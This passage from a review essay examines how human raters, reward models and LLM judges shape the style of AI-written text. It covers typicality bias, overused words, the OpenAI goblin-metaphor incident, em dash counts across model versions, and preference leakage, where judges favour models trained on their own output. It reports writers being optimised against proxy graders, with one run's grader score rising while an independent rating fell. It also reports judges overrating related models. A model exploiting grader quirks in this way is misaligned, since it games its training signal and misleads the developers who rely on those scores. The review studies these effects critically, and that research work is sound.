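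Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the real usefulness of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that a base model (one with only pretraining) gives the answer, and $\epsilon$ is noise. If $\alpha$ is above zero, raters prefer the more predictable of two equally useful answers.

*Verbalized Sampling* estimated $\alpha$ using HelpSteer, a dataset that rates each answer's correctness and overall helpfulness separately. The paper took 6,874 pairs of answers with the same prompt and the same correctness rating, and measured how predictable each answer was to two base models. The estimates were 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both with a standard error of 0.07. At the Llama estimate, an answer one standard deviation more predictable than its rival would be rated more helpful about 59% of the time.

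Some of this may be good judgment. Equally correct answers can differ in clarity or organisation, and a clear answer is often easier to predict. Matching answers on correctness doesn't remove that difference, so $\alpha$ probably overstates the bias.

The team then put this reward into the formula for the ideal end point of reinforcement learning, with $\beta$ again as the strength of the penalty for drifting:

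$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\; e^{r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta}$$

An exponent above 1 makes probable answers more probable and rare ones rarer. Human feedback alone could then narrow a model's writing towards its most typical answers, even if the reward model copied the raters perfectly.

The direction of this effect is convincing, but the estimate of its size isn't. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, whereas the team estimated $\alpha$ from the average per token. With $\alpha$ at 0.57 and $\beta$ at 0.1, the exponent is 6.7, which would narrow the range of answers drastically. If the formula used the per-token average instead, $\alpha$ would have to be divided by the number of tokens. For 200-token answers, the exponent would then be only about 1.03, so something else would have to cause most of the narrowing.

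Typicality bias also can't explain the best-known marks of machine style, which are words that base models hardly use. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (Juzek and Ward, 2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.2 3B with Llama Instruct, the version that had also been through SFT and DPO. Each model was given the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020 and wrote the rest. "Nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in the base model's text and 51.4 times in Llama Instruct's. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. Llama Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of those more often than the human authors had in the real second halves.

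So the overuse began after pretraining. Juzek and Ward attribute it to human feedback and consider the other stages unlikely causes, but the comparison can't separate its effect from theirs. If a model's SFT examples include text by other models, as NVIDIA's did, it can learn the words they overuse by imitation before any rater sees its output.

They therefore tested human taste directly. Llama Instruct wrote up to 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. The researchers removed versions with notorious words such as "delve", scored the rest by how many of the newly identified words they contained, and chose 30 pairs of versions that were similar in length but very different in score. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. After they excluded inattentive participants, 4,039 ratings remained.

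People chose the version with more of these words 52.4% of the time. Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant, but their test treats every rating as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs from the same set of 30. Their second analysis accounts for these repeated ratings, but it tests whether the rate differs from zero instead of from 50%. Its figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 points, which puts 52.4% 1.5 standard errors above an even split. If people had no preference, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

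If the preference is real, it could still matter. A choice rate of 52.4% corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.1, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 that would multiply the odds of the wordier style by about 2.6 at the ideal end point. But human raters' preferences don't easily explain the word with the largest increase, "nuanced", because raters seem to dislike it. When the high-scoring version contained the word, people chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the other pairs. The researchers hadn't planned that comparison, and they suggest that the word may have stood out and put people off.

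There is therefore fairly good evidence that human raters introduced a general preference for predictable text, but weak evidence that they introduced the preference for particular words.

### Where graders go further than people

Researchers can test how AI graders' preferences differ from people's by showing both the same pairs of responses and changing one feature at a time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, flattery and vagueness, all common in machine prose.

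For each feature, GPT-4o answered 100 questions. It then rewrote each answer to strengthen the feature, for example by adding jargon, and rewrote that version to remove the feature. The study compared the two rewrites with each other and left out the original answer, because rewriting tends to change other things too, and comparing two rewritten texts cancels out some of those changes.

Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The graders were four reward models and three LLM judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). The reward models chose the version with more of the feature at these rates:

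| Feature | Reward models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% |
| Flattery | below the human rate | about 50% |

Reward models chose the structured answer nearly nine times in ten. This is the highest figure in the table, but it is the weakest evidence that reward models exaggerate human preferences, because people also chose the structured answer nearly nine times in ten and the two disagreed on only about 15% of those pairs. A developer who replaced these reward models with human raters would probably still get a model that often uses lists.

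Length is different, because most people preferred the shorter answer and the reward models usually preferred the longer one. The human data cover only about 90 pairs, but the share of people preferring the longer answer is still unlikely to be above 44%. An earlier paper, *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023), reports that LLM judges favoured longer answers in creative writing and agreed with people less often when people had preferred the shorter answer.

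At 47.5%, the reward models were almost indifferent to jargon, whereas people clearly disliked it. That indifference would still affect training, because a writing model that drifted towards jargon wouldn't get the penalty human raters would have given it.

The LLM judges chose the more flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, while people were evenly split and the reward models chose it less often than people did. AI feedback can therefore push a model in different directions depending on the grader.

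### How much comes from the training labels

The team looked for the source of these preferences in the Skywork collection, the data used to train all four reward models. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, an answer was preferred 65.5% of the time when it was the only one with a list-like structure, and 54.4% of the time when it was the only one with jargon.

Bharadwaj and colleagues conclude that reward models can turn slight imbalances in their data into strong preferences. Their jargon figures don't quite fit that account, because the reward models chose jargon 47.5% of the time, slightly less often than the training labels did. The labels differed more from the new raters' choices than from the models'. Jargon may have tended to come with better answers in the training data, where nobody had separated it from other qualities, or the original labellers may have minded it less.

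The findings on length support the team's account better. The team reports that length was related to human choices in much the same way in the training data and the new pairs, yet the reward models tended to score longer answers higher. The difference seems to have arisen when the models learned from the labels.

Some of the preferences in the data may already have come from models. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the labels as the choices of human annotators, but the Skywork collection includes synthetic sets such as OffsetBias, in which language models helped to create the pairs.

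### Training graders on counterexamples

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to weaken the preferences with extra training pairs. For jargon, for example, they took pairs from the Skywork collection in which neither answer had any, and had GPT-4o add some to the rejected answer while leaving the preferred one unchanged. If jargon had been enough to make the reward model score a worse answer above a better one, training on the new pair would lower the worse answer's score. They made between 500 and 1,000 such pairs for each feature.

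On average, the gap between the reward models' choice rate and the human rate fell from 20.5 points to 10.0. Their disagreement with people on individual pairs fell less, from 39.4% to 32.5%. When the team trained on length, jargon and vagueness together, the models' choice rate dropped to just over 23% for jargon, close to the human 20.9%, and to 45.2% for length, well above the human 33.7%. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

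The smaller improvement on individual pairs matters more for training, because a grader can choose long answers as often as people do and still choose the wrong ones. Judging by the team's confidence intervals, agreement with people clearly improved only for jargon and vagueness. For length, the measured improvement was 3.4 points, but the interval runs from an 18-point improvement to an 11-point decline. For structure and flattery, agreement fell slightly, because the reward models hadn't been favouring those features more than people did and the correction targeted a bias that wasn't there.

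The test was also fairly easy, because GPT-4o wrote both the extra training pairs and the test pairs using the same rewriting instructions. A reward model could have done well by learning to recognise GPT-4o's version of jargon. Jargon that appears naturally in another model's answers would be a harder test.

### What happens when a model writes for a model

All of these pairs were fixed before grading. In reinforcement learning, the writing model changes in response to its grader, and small errors in the grader's preferences can build up over time. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tracked this process in creative writing.

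To capture human taste, they took pairs of human-written Reddit stories and counted the story with more votes as the better one. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, called the Gold evaluator, on 21,000 such pairs. On pairs it hadn't seen, it agreed with the votes 79% of the time. They then used it to label other pairs of human stories and trained the graders, smaller Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to reproduce its labels. Some graders gave only a verdict, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

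Next, each writing model produced two new stories for every prompt, a grader picked the better one, and DPO trained the model on that choice. This process repeated for about 460 steps. The Gold evaluator, which was not used in this training, compared stories from different stages. The team converted its choices into Elo ratings, the scale used in chess, on which a 400-point lead means winning ten times out of eleven.

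The Gold ratings rose substantially in most runs, so training with the graders did improve the writers by the Gold evaluator's standard. But a higher rating could come with extreme repetition. In one run, where the writer and the verdict-only grader each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories shared the same opening line when the Gold rating peaked. The team saw styles converge with both kinds of grader.

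The repetition probably lasted because the graders compared stories in pairs, so a line that both stories shared couldn't affect the verdict. The Gold evaluator also judged pairs and couldn't penalise a writer for starting nearly every story alike. Human raters who saw only one pair at a time could easily miss the repetition too.

In another run, the writer and grader were again 4-billion-parameter models, but this grader wrote out its reasoning. Between steps 320 and 460, the writer's rating from its own grader rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its Gold rating fell from 803 to 501. These ratings imply that the grader would choose the later version's story over the earlier version's about 72% of the time, while the Gold evaluator would do so about 15% of the time.

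A fall of that size wasn't typical. Across eight matched settings, Gold ratings ended an average of 130 points below their peak with graders that wrote out their reasoning, and 60 points below with those that gave only a verdict. Yet the graders that reasoned had agreed with the Gold evaluator more often on human stories, so a grader's accuracy on a fixed set of human texts was a poor guide to the results of training with it.

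No person judged the stories, so it is unknown whether they became worse to read. The Gold evaluator is a language model from the same Qwen3 family as the graders and writers. It was trained on human stories, so its ratings may be unreliable on the unusual machine stories that appear late in training. When Raychev and colleagues asked a different Qwen3 model to compare the best stories from the two kinds of training, it chose those from training with verdict-only graders in 42 of 80 cases. This is close to an even split, although those stories usually get higher Gold ratings.

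The experiment also had no group of writers trained on fresh human choices, so it can't show that human feedback would have produced more variety. Lee and colleagues made that comparison, but with short summaries and a grader from 2023. Repeating it with stories, current graders and a count of repeated phrases would measure much more directly what AI feedback adds. The experiment also didn't use its stories to train another model, so it couldn't show whether the shared opening line would spread to a successor, as OpenAI's goblin metaphors did.

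## OpenAI's goblin metaphors: a rewarded habit carried into later models

Between late 2025 and spring 2026, the models behind ChatGPT developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors. In *Where the goblins came from* (2026), OpenAI traced the habit to a reward it had used in training. The case is useful here because it covers several versions of commercial models.

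### A personality with a taste for goblins

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming at the time. It gives only the percentages, so both words could still have been very rare.

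With GPT-5.4, OpenAI and its users noticed a bigger increase. A second analysis found that the goblin metaphors were concentrated in replies to users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. Choosing it added a system prompt (instructions the model receives before the conversation) that asked for a playful, enthusiastic mentor who undercuts pretension through language. The part of the prompt that OpenAI published doesn't mention creatures.

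The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT. Some of the remaining third must have been legitimate, since people ask about folklore and fantasy games.

To find the cause, OpenAI used its coding tool, Codex, to compare reinforcement-learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out, giving higher scores to outputs with either word in 76.2% of the datasets audited. OpenAI doesn't report how many datasets there were or how much higher the scores were, so the figure doesn't show how strong the effect was.

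### Why the habit spread beyond the prompt

OpenAI applied this reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt, but during training, mentions of creatures increased by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the prompt. For example, if goblins had become three times as common in Nerdy answers, they would have become about three times as common in other answers, though from a much lower starting point. The model uses the same parameters for both kinds of answer, so a change that makes a word more likely under one prompt can make it more likely under others.

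The amount of spread varies, however, with the system prompt used in training. The goblins prompted Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) to run a controlled experiment, reported in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They trained two small open models to pick up one of four habits, such as saying "goblin" or praising the user, under one of 15 system prompts. They then tested the resulting 120 models under the other prompts. A habit learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while habits learned under some other prompts stayed mostly where they were.

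Zhao and colleagues could partly predict, before training, how closely a habit would stay tied to its training prompt. They measured how far the model's internal activations under each prompt were from its activations under the default prompt. The greater the distance, the more the habit stayed tied to the training prompt, with an average correlation of 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. They also tried to reduce this distance by first training a model to respond under a playful prompt as it did by default. Habits learned afterwards spread more to other prompts. For the goblin habit, the gap between its rate under the training prompt and its average rate under other prompts fell from 61.9 to 51.3 percentage points.

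A gap of 51 points is still large, so a habit rewarded in a playful persona doesn't have to spread beyond it the way OpenAI's did. The experiment differs from the incident, though, because its models imitated examples that all contained the word, whereas OpenAI's model learned from a reward that favoured the word only on some tasks.

### How the next model could inherit it

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that would carry the habit further:

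1. A reward encourages a playful style.
2. Some of the highly rewarded answers happen to contain goblins.
3. Reinforcement learning makes such answers more probable, so goblins appear more often in the model's output.
4. OpenAI uses some of that output as examples for SFT.
5. A model trained on the examples learns to imitate them, goblins included.

Once the text becomes an SFT example, the habit can persist without the original reward. Reusing the text could also spread the habit to other contexts. If developers pair a Nerdy answer with an ordinary prompt, the model learns to write about goblins in ordinary conversation. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, this kind of training made habits spread furthest. OpenAI doesn't say which prompts accompanied the reused answers.

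The evidence that the habit reached another model comes from GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality but mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. A search of its supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data found many examples containing both words. The search also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

This fits the loop, but it doesn't show that the reused text caused the increase. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the source of the problem, so the same faulty reward may have affected it directly. To separate the two effects, OpenAI would have to train one copy of GPT-5.5 without the creature examples and another without the reward, and it reports doing neither. It is well established that the habit persisted across versions and that text containing it entered a later model's training data,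 but how much of the increase that text caused is unknown.

### The remedies, and how long they took

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's answers. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out data containing creature words.

This came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to the model's Codex prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the wording, which bans mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are unambiguously relevant. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it from the model's parameters, and OpenAI published a command for users who want to delete the instruction and bring the goblin metaphors back. If a developer collected training text from GPT-5.5 without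 such an instruction, that text could contain the metaphors.

There is little public evidence on what happened next. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026), a study by the marketing agency Graphite, dates the overuse of goblins to GPT-5.1 through GPT-5.5. That implies the overuse had ended by GPT-5.6 Sol, as expected if the filtering and the change of reward worked. But this is weak evidence, because Druck mentions these dates only in passing and refers to OpenAI's account.

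About four months passed between the first count and the retirement of the personality. That was fairly quick, but another model had already started training on the affected data. Goblins were an easy case, because the word is rare enough in ordinary answers that a few examples attract attention, and anyone can search for it. Even so, the first count included it only because one researcher had personally noticed it. Developers would have no such obvious term to search for if a model slightly overused a common phrase or slightly favoured a certain way of ending paragraphs. Filtering would also be harder, because a developer can't delete every example with a neat final sentence the way it can delete every example with an irrelevant troll.

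### The unidentified grader

OpenAI calls the source of the reward a "reward signal" and doesn't say what kind of grader produced it. The grader could have been a reward model trained on human choices or an LLM judge given a description of the personality, so we can't count the incident as a failure of AI feedback specifically.

Either kind of grader could easily make this mistake. OpenAI concedes that a single "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless or even charming. A grader that sees one answer at a time can't tell that thousands of others contain the same joke. The shared opening line in the stories of Raychev and colleagues probably lasted for a similar reason.

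If the grader was a model, its scores could have passed on other traits besides the use of one word. In experiments reported in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge's scores alone transmitted a trait to the model trained on them, even though the part of the reward that carried the trait made up only a few per cent of the reward's variance.

OpenAI counted goblins only in text its models wrote. It published no evidence that GPT-5.5 preferred them when judging other texts. To test whether such a preference grew from model to model, OpenAI could show GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 pairs of answers that are identical except that one contains a creature metaphor, and count how often each model chooses the one with the metaphor.

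### Em dashes and "delve" across model versions

Other verbal habits have been tracked for longer, and the best known have become less common. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked 12 models for essays of about 1,000 words on ten everyday topics and counted the em dashes. Graphite later counted them in articles by Claude models on nearly 10,000 topics. Franzen (2026) gives the raw rates in *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human*.

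| Model, in order of release within each company | Em dashes per 1,000 words | Figure from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 4.12 | Freeburg |
| OpenAI GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | Freeburg |
| OpenAI GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | Freeburg |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | Freeburg |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 2.92 | Franzen |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.015 | Franzen |

The em dash rate of OpenAI's models more than doubled from GPT-4o to GPT-4.1, then fell below the average of 3.23 that Freeburg found in eight published human essays. That average is a loose benchmark because the essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12. Low model rates are also noisy, and a second run put GPT-5.4 at 0.75, but the drop from GPT-4.1 is much too large to be noise. Claude's fall between Opus 4.6 and Opus 5 is less certain because the two studies used different prompts. The fall from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, which uses about one em dash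 per 67,000 words, comes from a single study. The October update of Graphite's *AI Tells* (2026) also puts GPT-6 Astra 95% below GPT-5.

Developers probably caused at least part of this deliberately. According to Brewster (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced in November 2025 that the company had tuned GPT-5.1 to suppress em dashes. Druck, speaking to Franzen, guessed that developers have set up tests for well-known habits. The counts can't show which training decisions mattered.

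Meanwhile, em dashes became more common in published writing. In 1,276 essays from 143 Substack publications, Brewster found that the rate rose from about one per 1,000 words before ChatGPT to nearly five in 2026. Web text that future models may learn from is therefore gaining em dashes while the newest models hardly use them. Later stages of training can evidently overcome any influence from the training text, at least for a punctuation mark so widely noticed.

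Overuse of "delve" had begun to decline earlier. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Juzek and Ward had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini write scientific abstracts from the same summaries. GPT-4o mini still overused "delve", but less than GPT-3.5 did, and it no longer overused "boasts". It used "underscore" significantly more than GPT-3.5 did. The researchers warn that their method may have contributed to these differences, because GPT-3.5 wrote the summaries for both models.

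Published papers show a similar turnover. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) tracks 17 words associated with AI writing across 44 years of papers from a major conference on human–computer interaction. By 2024, 11 of them had more than doubled from their 2021–2022 level. By 2026, only six of the 17 were at more than double that level, and seven of the original 11 had fallen below it. The researchers think newer models stopped producing these words, rather than that writers learned to avoid them, because only some of the words declined.

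*An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) offers some support for that explanation. Several Korean marker words peaked in 2024 or 2025 and then declined, while others kept rising. In the researchers' tests, Claude Sonnet 5 used the rising words at least as often as real abstracts from 2026 did, but used the declining ones at only 6% to 20% of the real rate. However, the researchers chose the declining words because their use was unusually high in 2024, so some decline was likely anyway.

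These declines are evidence against a simple version of entrenchment in which each generation exaggerates every habit of the last, but they don't show that machine style as a whole is disappearing. Graphite also counts "tells", meaning words, phrases and sentence patterns that a model uses at least twice as often as human writers. The number fell from 3,746 in Claude Opus 4 to 3,059 in Opus 4.6, 2,666 in Opus 5 and 2,548 in Opus 5.5. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had about 3,700 tells, slightly more than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the two models shared only 45% of the tells found in either. Astra had almost stopped using em dashes, but it used corrective phrasing such as "rather than" and "not just" 12 times as often as people did.

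Public attention may therefore determine which habits disappear, but it is slow and imprecise. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of research and public complaints, notes that published studies usually test earlier generations of models, while people who complain online often leave out the exact version. In the CHI papers, the features that did not reverse were denser word choice and a wider vocabulary, which a list of suspicious words would not catch.

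## Judges that favour models trained on their own output

OpenAI's goblin metaphors reached GPT-5.5's training data through text, but OpenAI didn't report whether its models favoured such text when grading. A study of other models comes closer to linking the spread of a style through training data with a judge's preference for that style. If a judge scores its own style highly, and a new model has learned that style from the judge's text, the judge may overrate the new model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this effect in *Preference Leakage*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026. Unlike self-preference, preference leakage doesn't require the judge to see its own text, only to grade a "student", a model trained on its answers.

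### Measuring the leakage

Li and colleagues had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection. They fine-tuned a separate copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers, then did the same with Qwen2.5 14B. They started from versions that had only been pretrained, because the released chat versions might already have learned from other models' answers. The fine-tuned models then answered questions from two public tests, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, and the three models that had written the training answers chose between their answers to these questions.

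Let $w_{ij}$ be the share of comparisons that judge $j$ awards to the student of model $i$. For two models $i$ and $j$, the preference leakage score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w_{ii}-\bar w_i}{\bar w_i}+\frac{w_{jj}-\bar w_j}{\bar w_j}\right), \qquad \bar w_i=\frac{w_{ii}+w_{ij}}{2}$$

where $\bar w_j$ is the same average for the other student. Suppose a judge gives its own student 60% of the wins, the other judge gives that student 40%, and the same holds in reverse. Each student's average is 50%, each judge exceeds it by 10 points, and 10/50 gives a score of 20%. In a real case from AlpacaEval, GPT-4o gave its own Mistral student 55.1% of the wins and Gemini gave that student 36.8%, for a score of 18.4%.

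If there are no ties, the formula simplifies to $d/4a(1-a)$, where $d$ is the gap between the two judges and $a$ is a student's average win rate. When the students are evenly matched, the score is the gap between the judges in percentage points. The score can't show which judge is wrong, and it misses any preference the judges share. If GPT-4o and Llama both gave GPT-4o's student 60% of the wins, the score would be zero, even if that student's answers were no better.

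| Pair of judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.8% | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10.4% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −3.5% | 0.9% |

These are averages over the two tests. The three highest scores for each student all involve Gemini. The pattern was similar in a small human check, in which three annotators compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions. Relative to the annotators' choices, Gemini favoured its own students most, GPT-4o less and Llama least.

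The largest effects are too big to be chance. When the team resampled the Arena-Hard questions, the score for GPT-4o with Gemini stayed clearly above zero for both students. But the exact size depends on the wording of the judges' instructions. Changing it moved the Arena-Hard score for that pair from 28.7% to 38.7%, so a difference of a few points between two settings means little.

Li and colleagues also looked for leakage on a real leaderboard. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a GPT-4 model as its judge, whereas LMArena uses votes from people. Three Vicuna models, which were trained on text from GPT models, ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval than on LMArena. The shift is small, the three models are closely related, and many other differences between the leaderboards could have caused it.

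### Style without recognition

A judge might favour models trained on its output because it can recognise their answers. Li and colleagues tested this by asking each judge whether an answer came from a model trained on its text. The judges were right between 41% and 53% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When shown two answers side by side, GPT-4o and Gemini again did about as well as guessing, and Llama picked the right one only 29.8% of the time.

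A small classifier could nevertheless tell the students' answers apart. After training on 80% of the answers, it identified which of the three students had written each of the rest with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 33% for guessing. The students' training had therefore left clear differences in the text, and these could affect the judges' choices even though the judges couldn't identify the source when asked.

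Recognition may matter more when a judge grades its own text. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports stronger self-preference for answers that the judge identified as its own. Predictability didn't fully explain the preference. On a ratio where 1 means no self-preference, the answers each judge found easiest to predict still scored 1.48 on a coding test, but only 1.03 on a medical one.

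Li and colleagues tested which features carried the leakage by having Qwen3 8B rewrite the students' answers, removing one kind of feature at a time while keeping the meaning. Gemini 2.0 replaced Gemini 1.5 as a judge because the older model was no longer available.

| Answers the judges saw | GPT-4o and Gemini | Llama and Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.5% | 18.8% |
| Style removed | 9.0% | 14.6% |
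| Format removed | 9.8% | 14.5% |
| Wording changed | 11.2% | 18.2% |

Style here includes tone and sentence rhythm. Removing it nearly halved the score for GPT-4o with Gemini but had much less effect on Llama with Gemini. Some of the drop may come from the rewriting itself, since passing every answer through Qwen3 makes the two students sound more alike whatever the instructions. Rewriting the answers without asking Qwen3 to remove any feature would have shown how much of the drop this explains.

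*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect for self-preference. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote two models' answers in the same "attractive" style, Llama 3.1 8B's excess preference for its own answers fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. These experiments are good evidence that style is one cause of the bias. But a substantial part of the bias remained after the rewriting, and it could come from content, such as which points an answer includes.

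### How far the style travels

Developers rarely train on one model's text alone, so Li and colleagues tested mixtures. They kept the total at 30,000 examples but took only 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% from the judge, with the rest either written by humans or generated by various other models. The score rose with the judge's share, and they found no threshold below which the leakage disappeared.

They also passed the text through an intermediate model. A Mistral student trained on the judge's answers wrote new answers, and a fresh copy of Mistral trained on those. Although the second student never trained on the judge's own text, the average score was 19.3% when the two rounds used the same prompts and 22.3% when they used different ones, compared with 23.6% for direct training. The score fell on Arena-Hard from 28.7% to about 18%, but rose on AlpacaEval from 18.4% to 20.7% with the same prompts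 and 26.3% with different ones. The judge's style clearly survived the extra generation, but these figures don't show whether it weakened.

*Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) examined two small models trained on text from DeepSeek-R1 and twelve later models built from them. All twelve still showed DeepSeek-R1's signature. In one test it was stronger than in the parent model for seven of the twelve, and in the other for only three. The signature persisted but did not grow steadily, so the result supports only the weaker form of entrenchment.

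Leakage also occurs, though less strongly, when a judge evaluates models trained on the output of another model in its family. When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged models trained on the output of GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, the leakage score was 8.9%. With the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro as judges, it was 2.8%. This resembles the small advantage that reward models give to text from their own base model. It suggests that a company's next model could favour text in the style of the last one, though less than the last one did.

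### Replications and criticism

One weakness of the preference leakage score is that it compares two judges with each other instead of with an independent standard. In tests by Chen and colleagues, Qwen2.5 72B preferred its own answers to Llama 3.1 70B's 52.3% of the time, while Llama split its choices evenly. Li's formula would give a score of about 2.3%. But a panel of three other models chose Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, which suggests that Qwen slightly underrated its own answers and Llama overrated its own. The panel is also imperfect, as it agreed with people on only 74 of 100 sampled comparisons.

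Judges favour related models even when studies check their scores against an outside standard. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) found that most judges overrated answers from their own model or family relative to both human labels and six unrelated judges. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that judges gave higher scores to models that functioned more like them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Part of that correlation arises because accurate models tend to resemble one another, but the relationship remained significant after controlling for accuracy. Neither result isolates the effect of training on a judge's text, because the models could be similar for other reasons.

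A more direct test found no consistent leakage. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues (2026), in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, used Claude Sonnet 5 to write 4,000 examples of feedback for dental hygiene students. They trained two small models on sets of 1,000, 2,000 or 3,800 examples, with a tenth of each set held out for validation, and had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol score the results on seven qualities. If Claude favoured models trained on Claude's text, its scores should have risen relative to GPT's as the training set grew. They rose in three of 14 comparisons, fell in six, and showed no clear change in five.

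This is weak evidence against leakage. Even the smallest training sets consisted entirely of Claude's text, and 900 examples may be enough to learn a style. Li and colleagues varied the judge's share of the data, while DeShong and colleagues varied only the amount. The judge was also a successor to the model that wrote the examples, and Li and colleagues' scores for related models were much lower. DeShong and colleagues call GPT-6.1 Sol an imperfect control because its scores were unusual on several qualities.

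The type of task probably matters too. In *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the training examples and judged the student models on procedural tasks. GPT-5.4 agreed with at least 93% of Claude's verdicts in every configuration, so any favouritism was small. That is compatible with Li's results, in which leakage was lowest for mathematics and higher for writing and programming.

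### Imitation compared with feedback

Li and colleagues also tested direct preference optimisation (DPO). They first fine-tuned Mistral on human-written answers, then had it write two answers to each prompt. GPT-4o or Gemini picked the better one, and Mistral was trained on those choices with DPO. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the judges' own answers. When, without any training, they put four of a judge's answers in the prompt as examples, the score was −2.7%.

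Li and colleagues relate the gap to earlier findings that training on pairs makes models memorise less. A simpler explanation is that in SFT the student imitates every word of a full answer by the judge, while in DPO it learns only which of two of its own answers the judge preferred. A judge with a distinctive way of closing a paragraph can pass it on directly by writing examples. When the judge only grades, as in Sharma and colleagues' toy problem, it can't pass on the habit until the student produces something similar.

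So the source of the example answers appears to matter much more than the choice of judge in spreading one particular model's style. But the 5.2% figure doesn't rule out that AI feedback spreads machine style in general. If GPT-4o and Gemini both rewarded the style that language models share, both students would move towards it, and a score based on the difference between the judges would stay near zero.

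Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, used a measure that doesn't have this limitation. They followed two open families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through each stage of training. They had every version write short stories and used the other family's pretrained model to measure how predictable the stories were. After SFT, Zephyr's stories were 24.9% less surprising per token than before it. After DPO the figure was 24.0%, so DPO added nothing. OLMo-2 showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, with 9.2% after SFT and 7.0% after DPO.

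DPO did make the stories more predictable to each family's own fully trained model than they were after SFT, and part of that change was specific to the family. The shift towards prose that any model can predict again came mainly from imitation.

Reinforcement learning may pass on more of a judge's preferences than a single round of DPO, because the judge keeps scoring new answers as the student changes. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) reports 814 reinforcement learning experiments in which models with 7 or 8 billion parameters were trained to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The form a grader rewarded affected the student's answers to new questions, but the grader's knowledge about individual answers hardly did. In all eight runs that tested a grader favouring long answers, the student's answers to new questions became longer.

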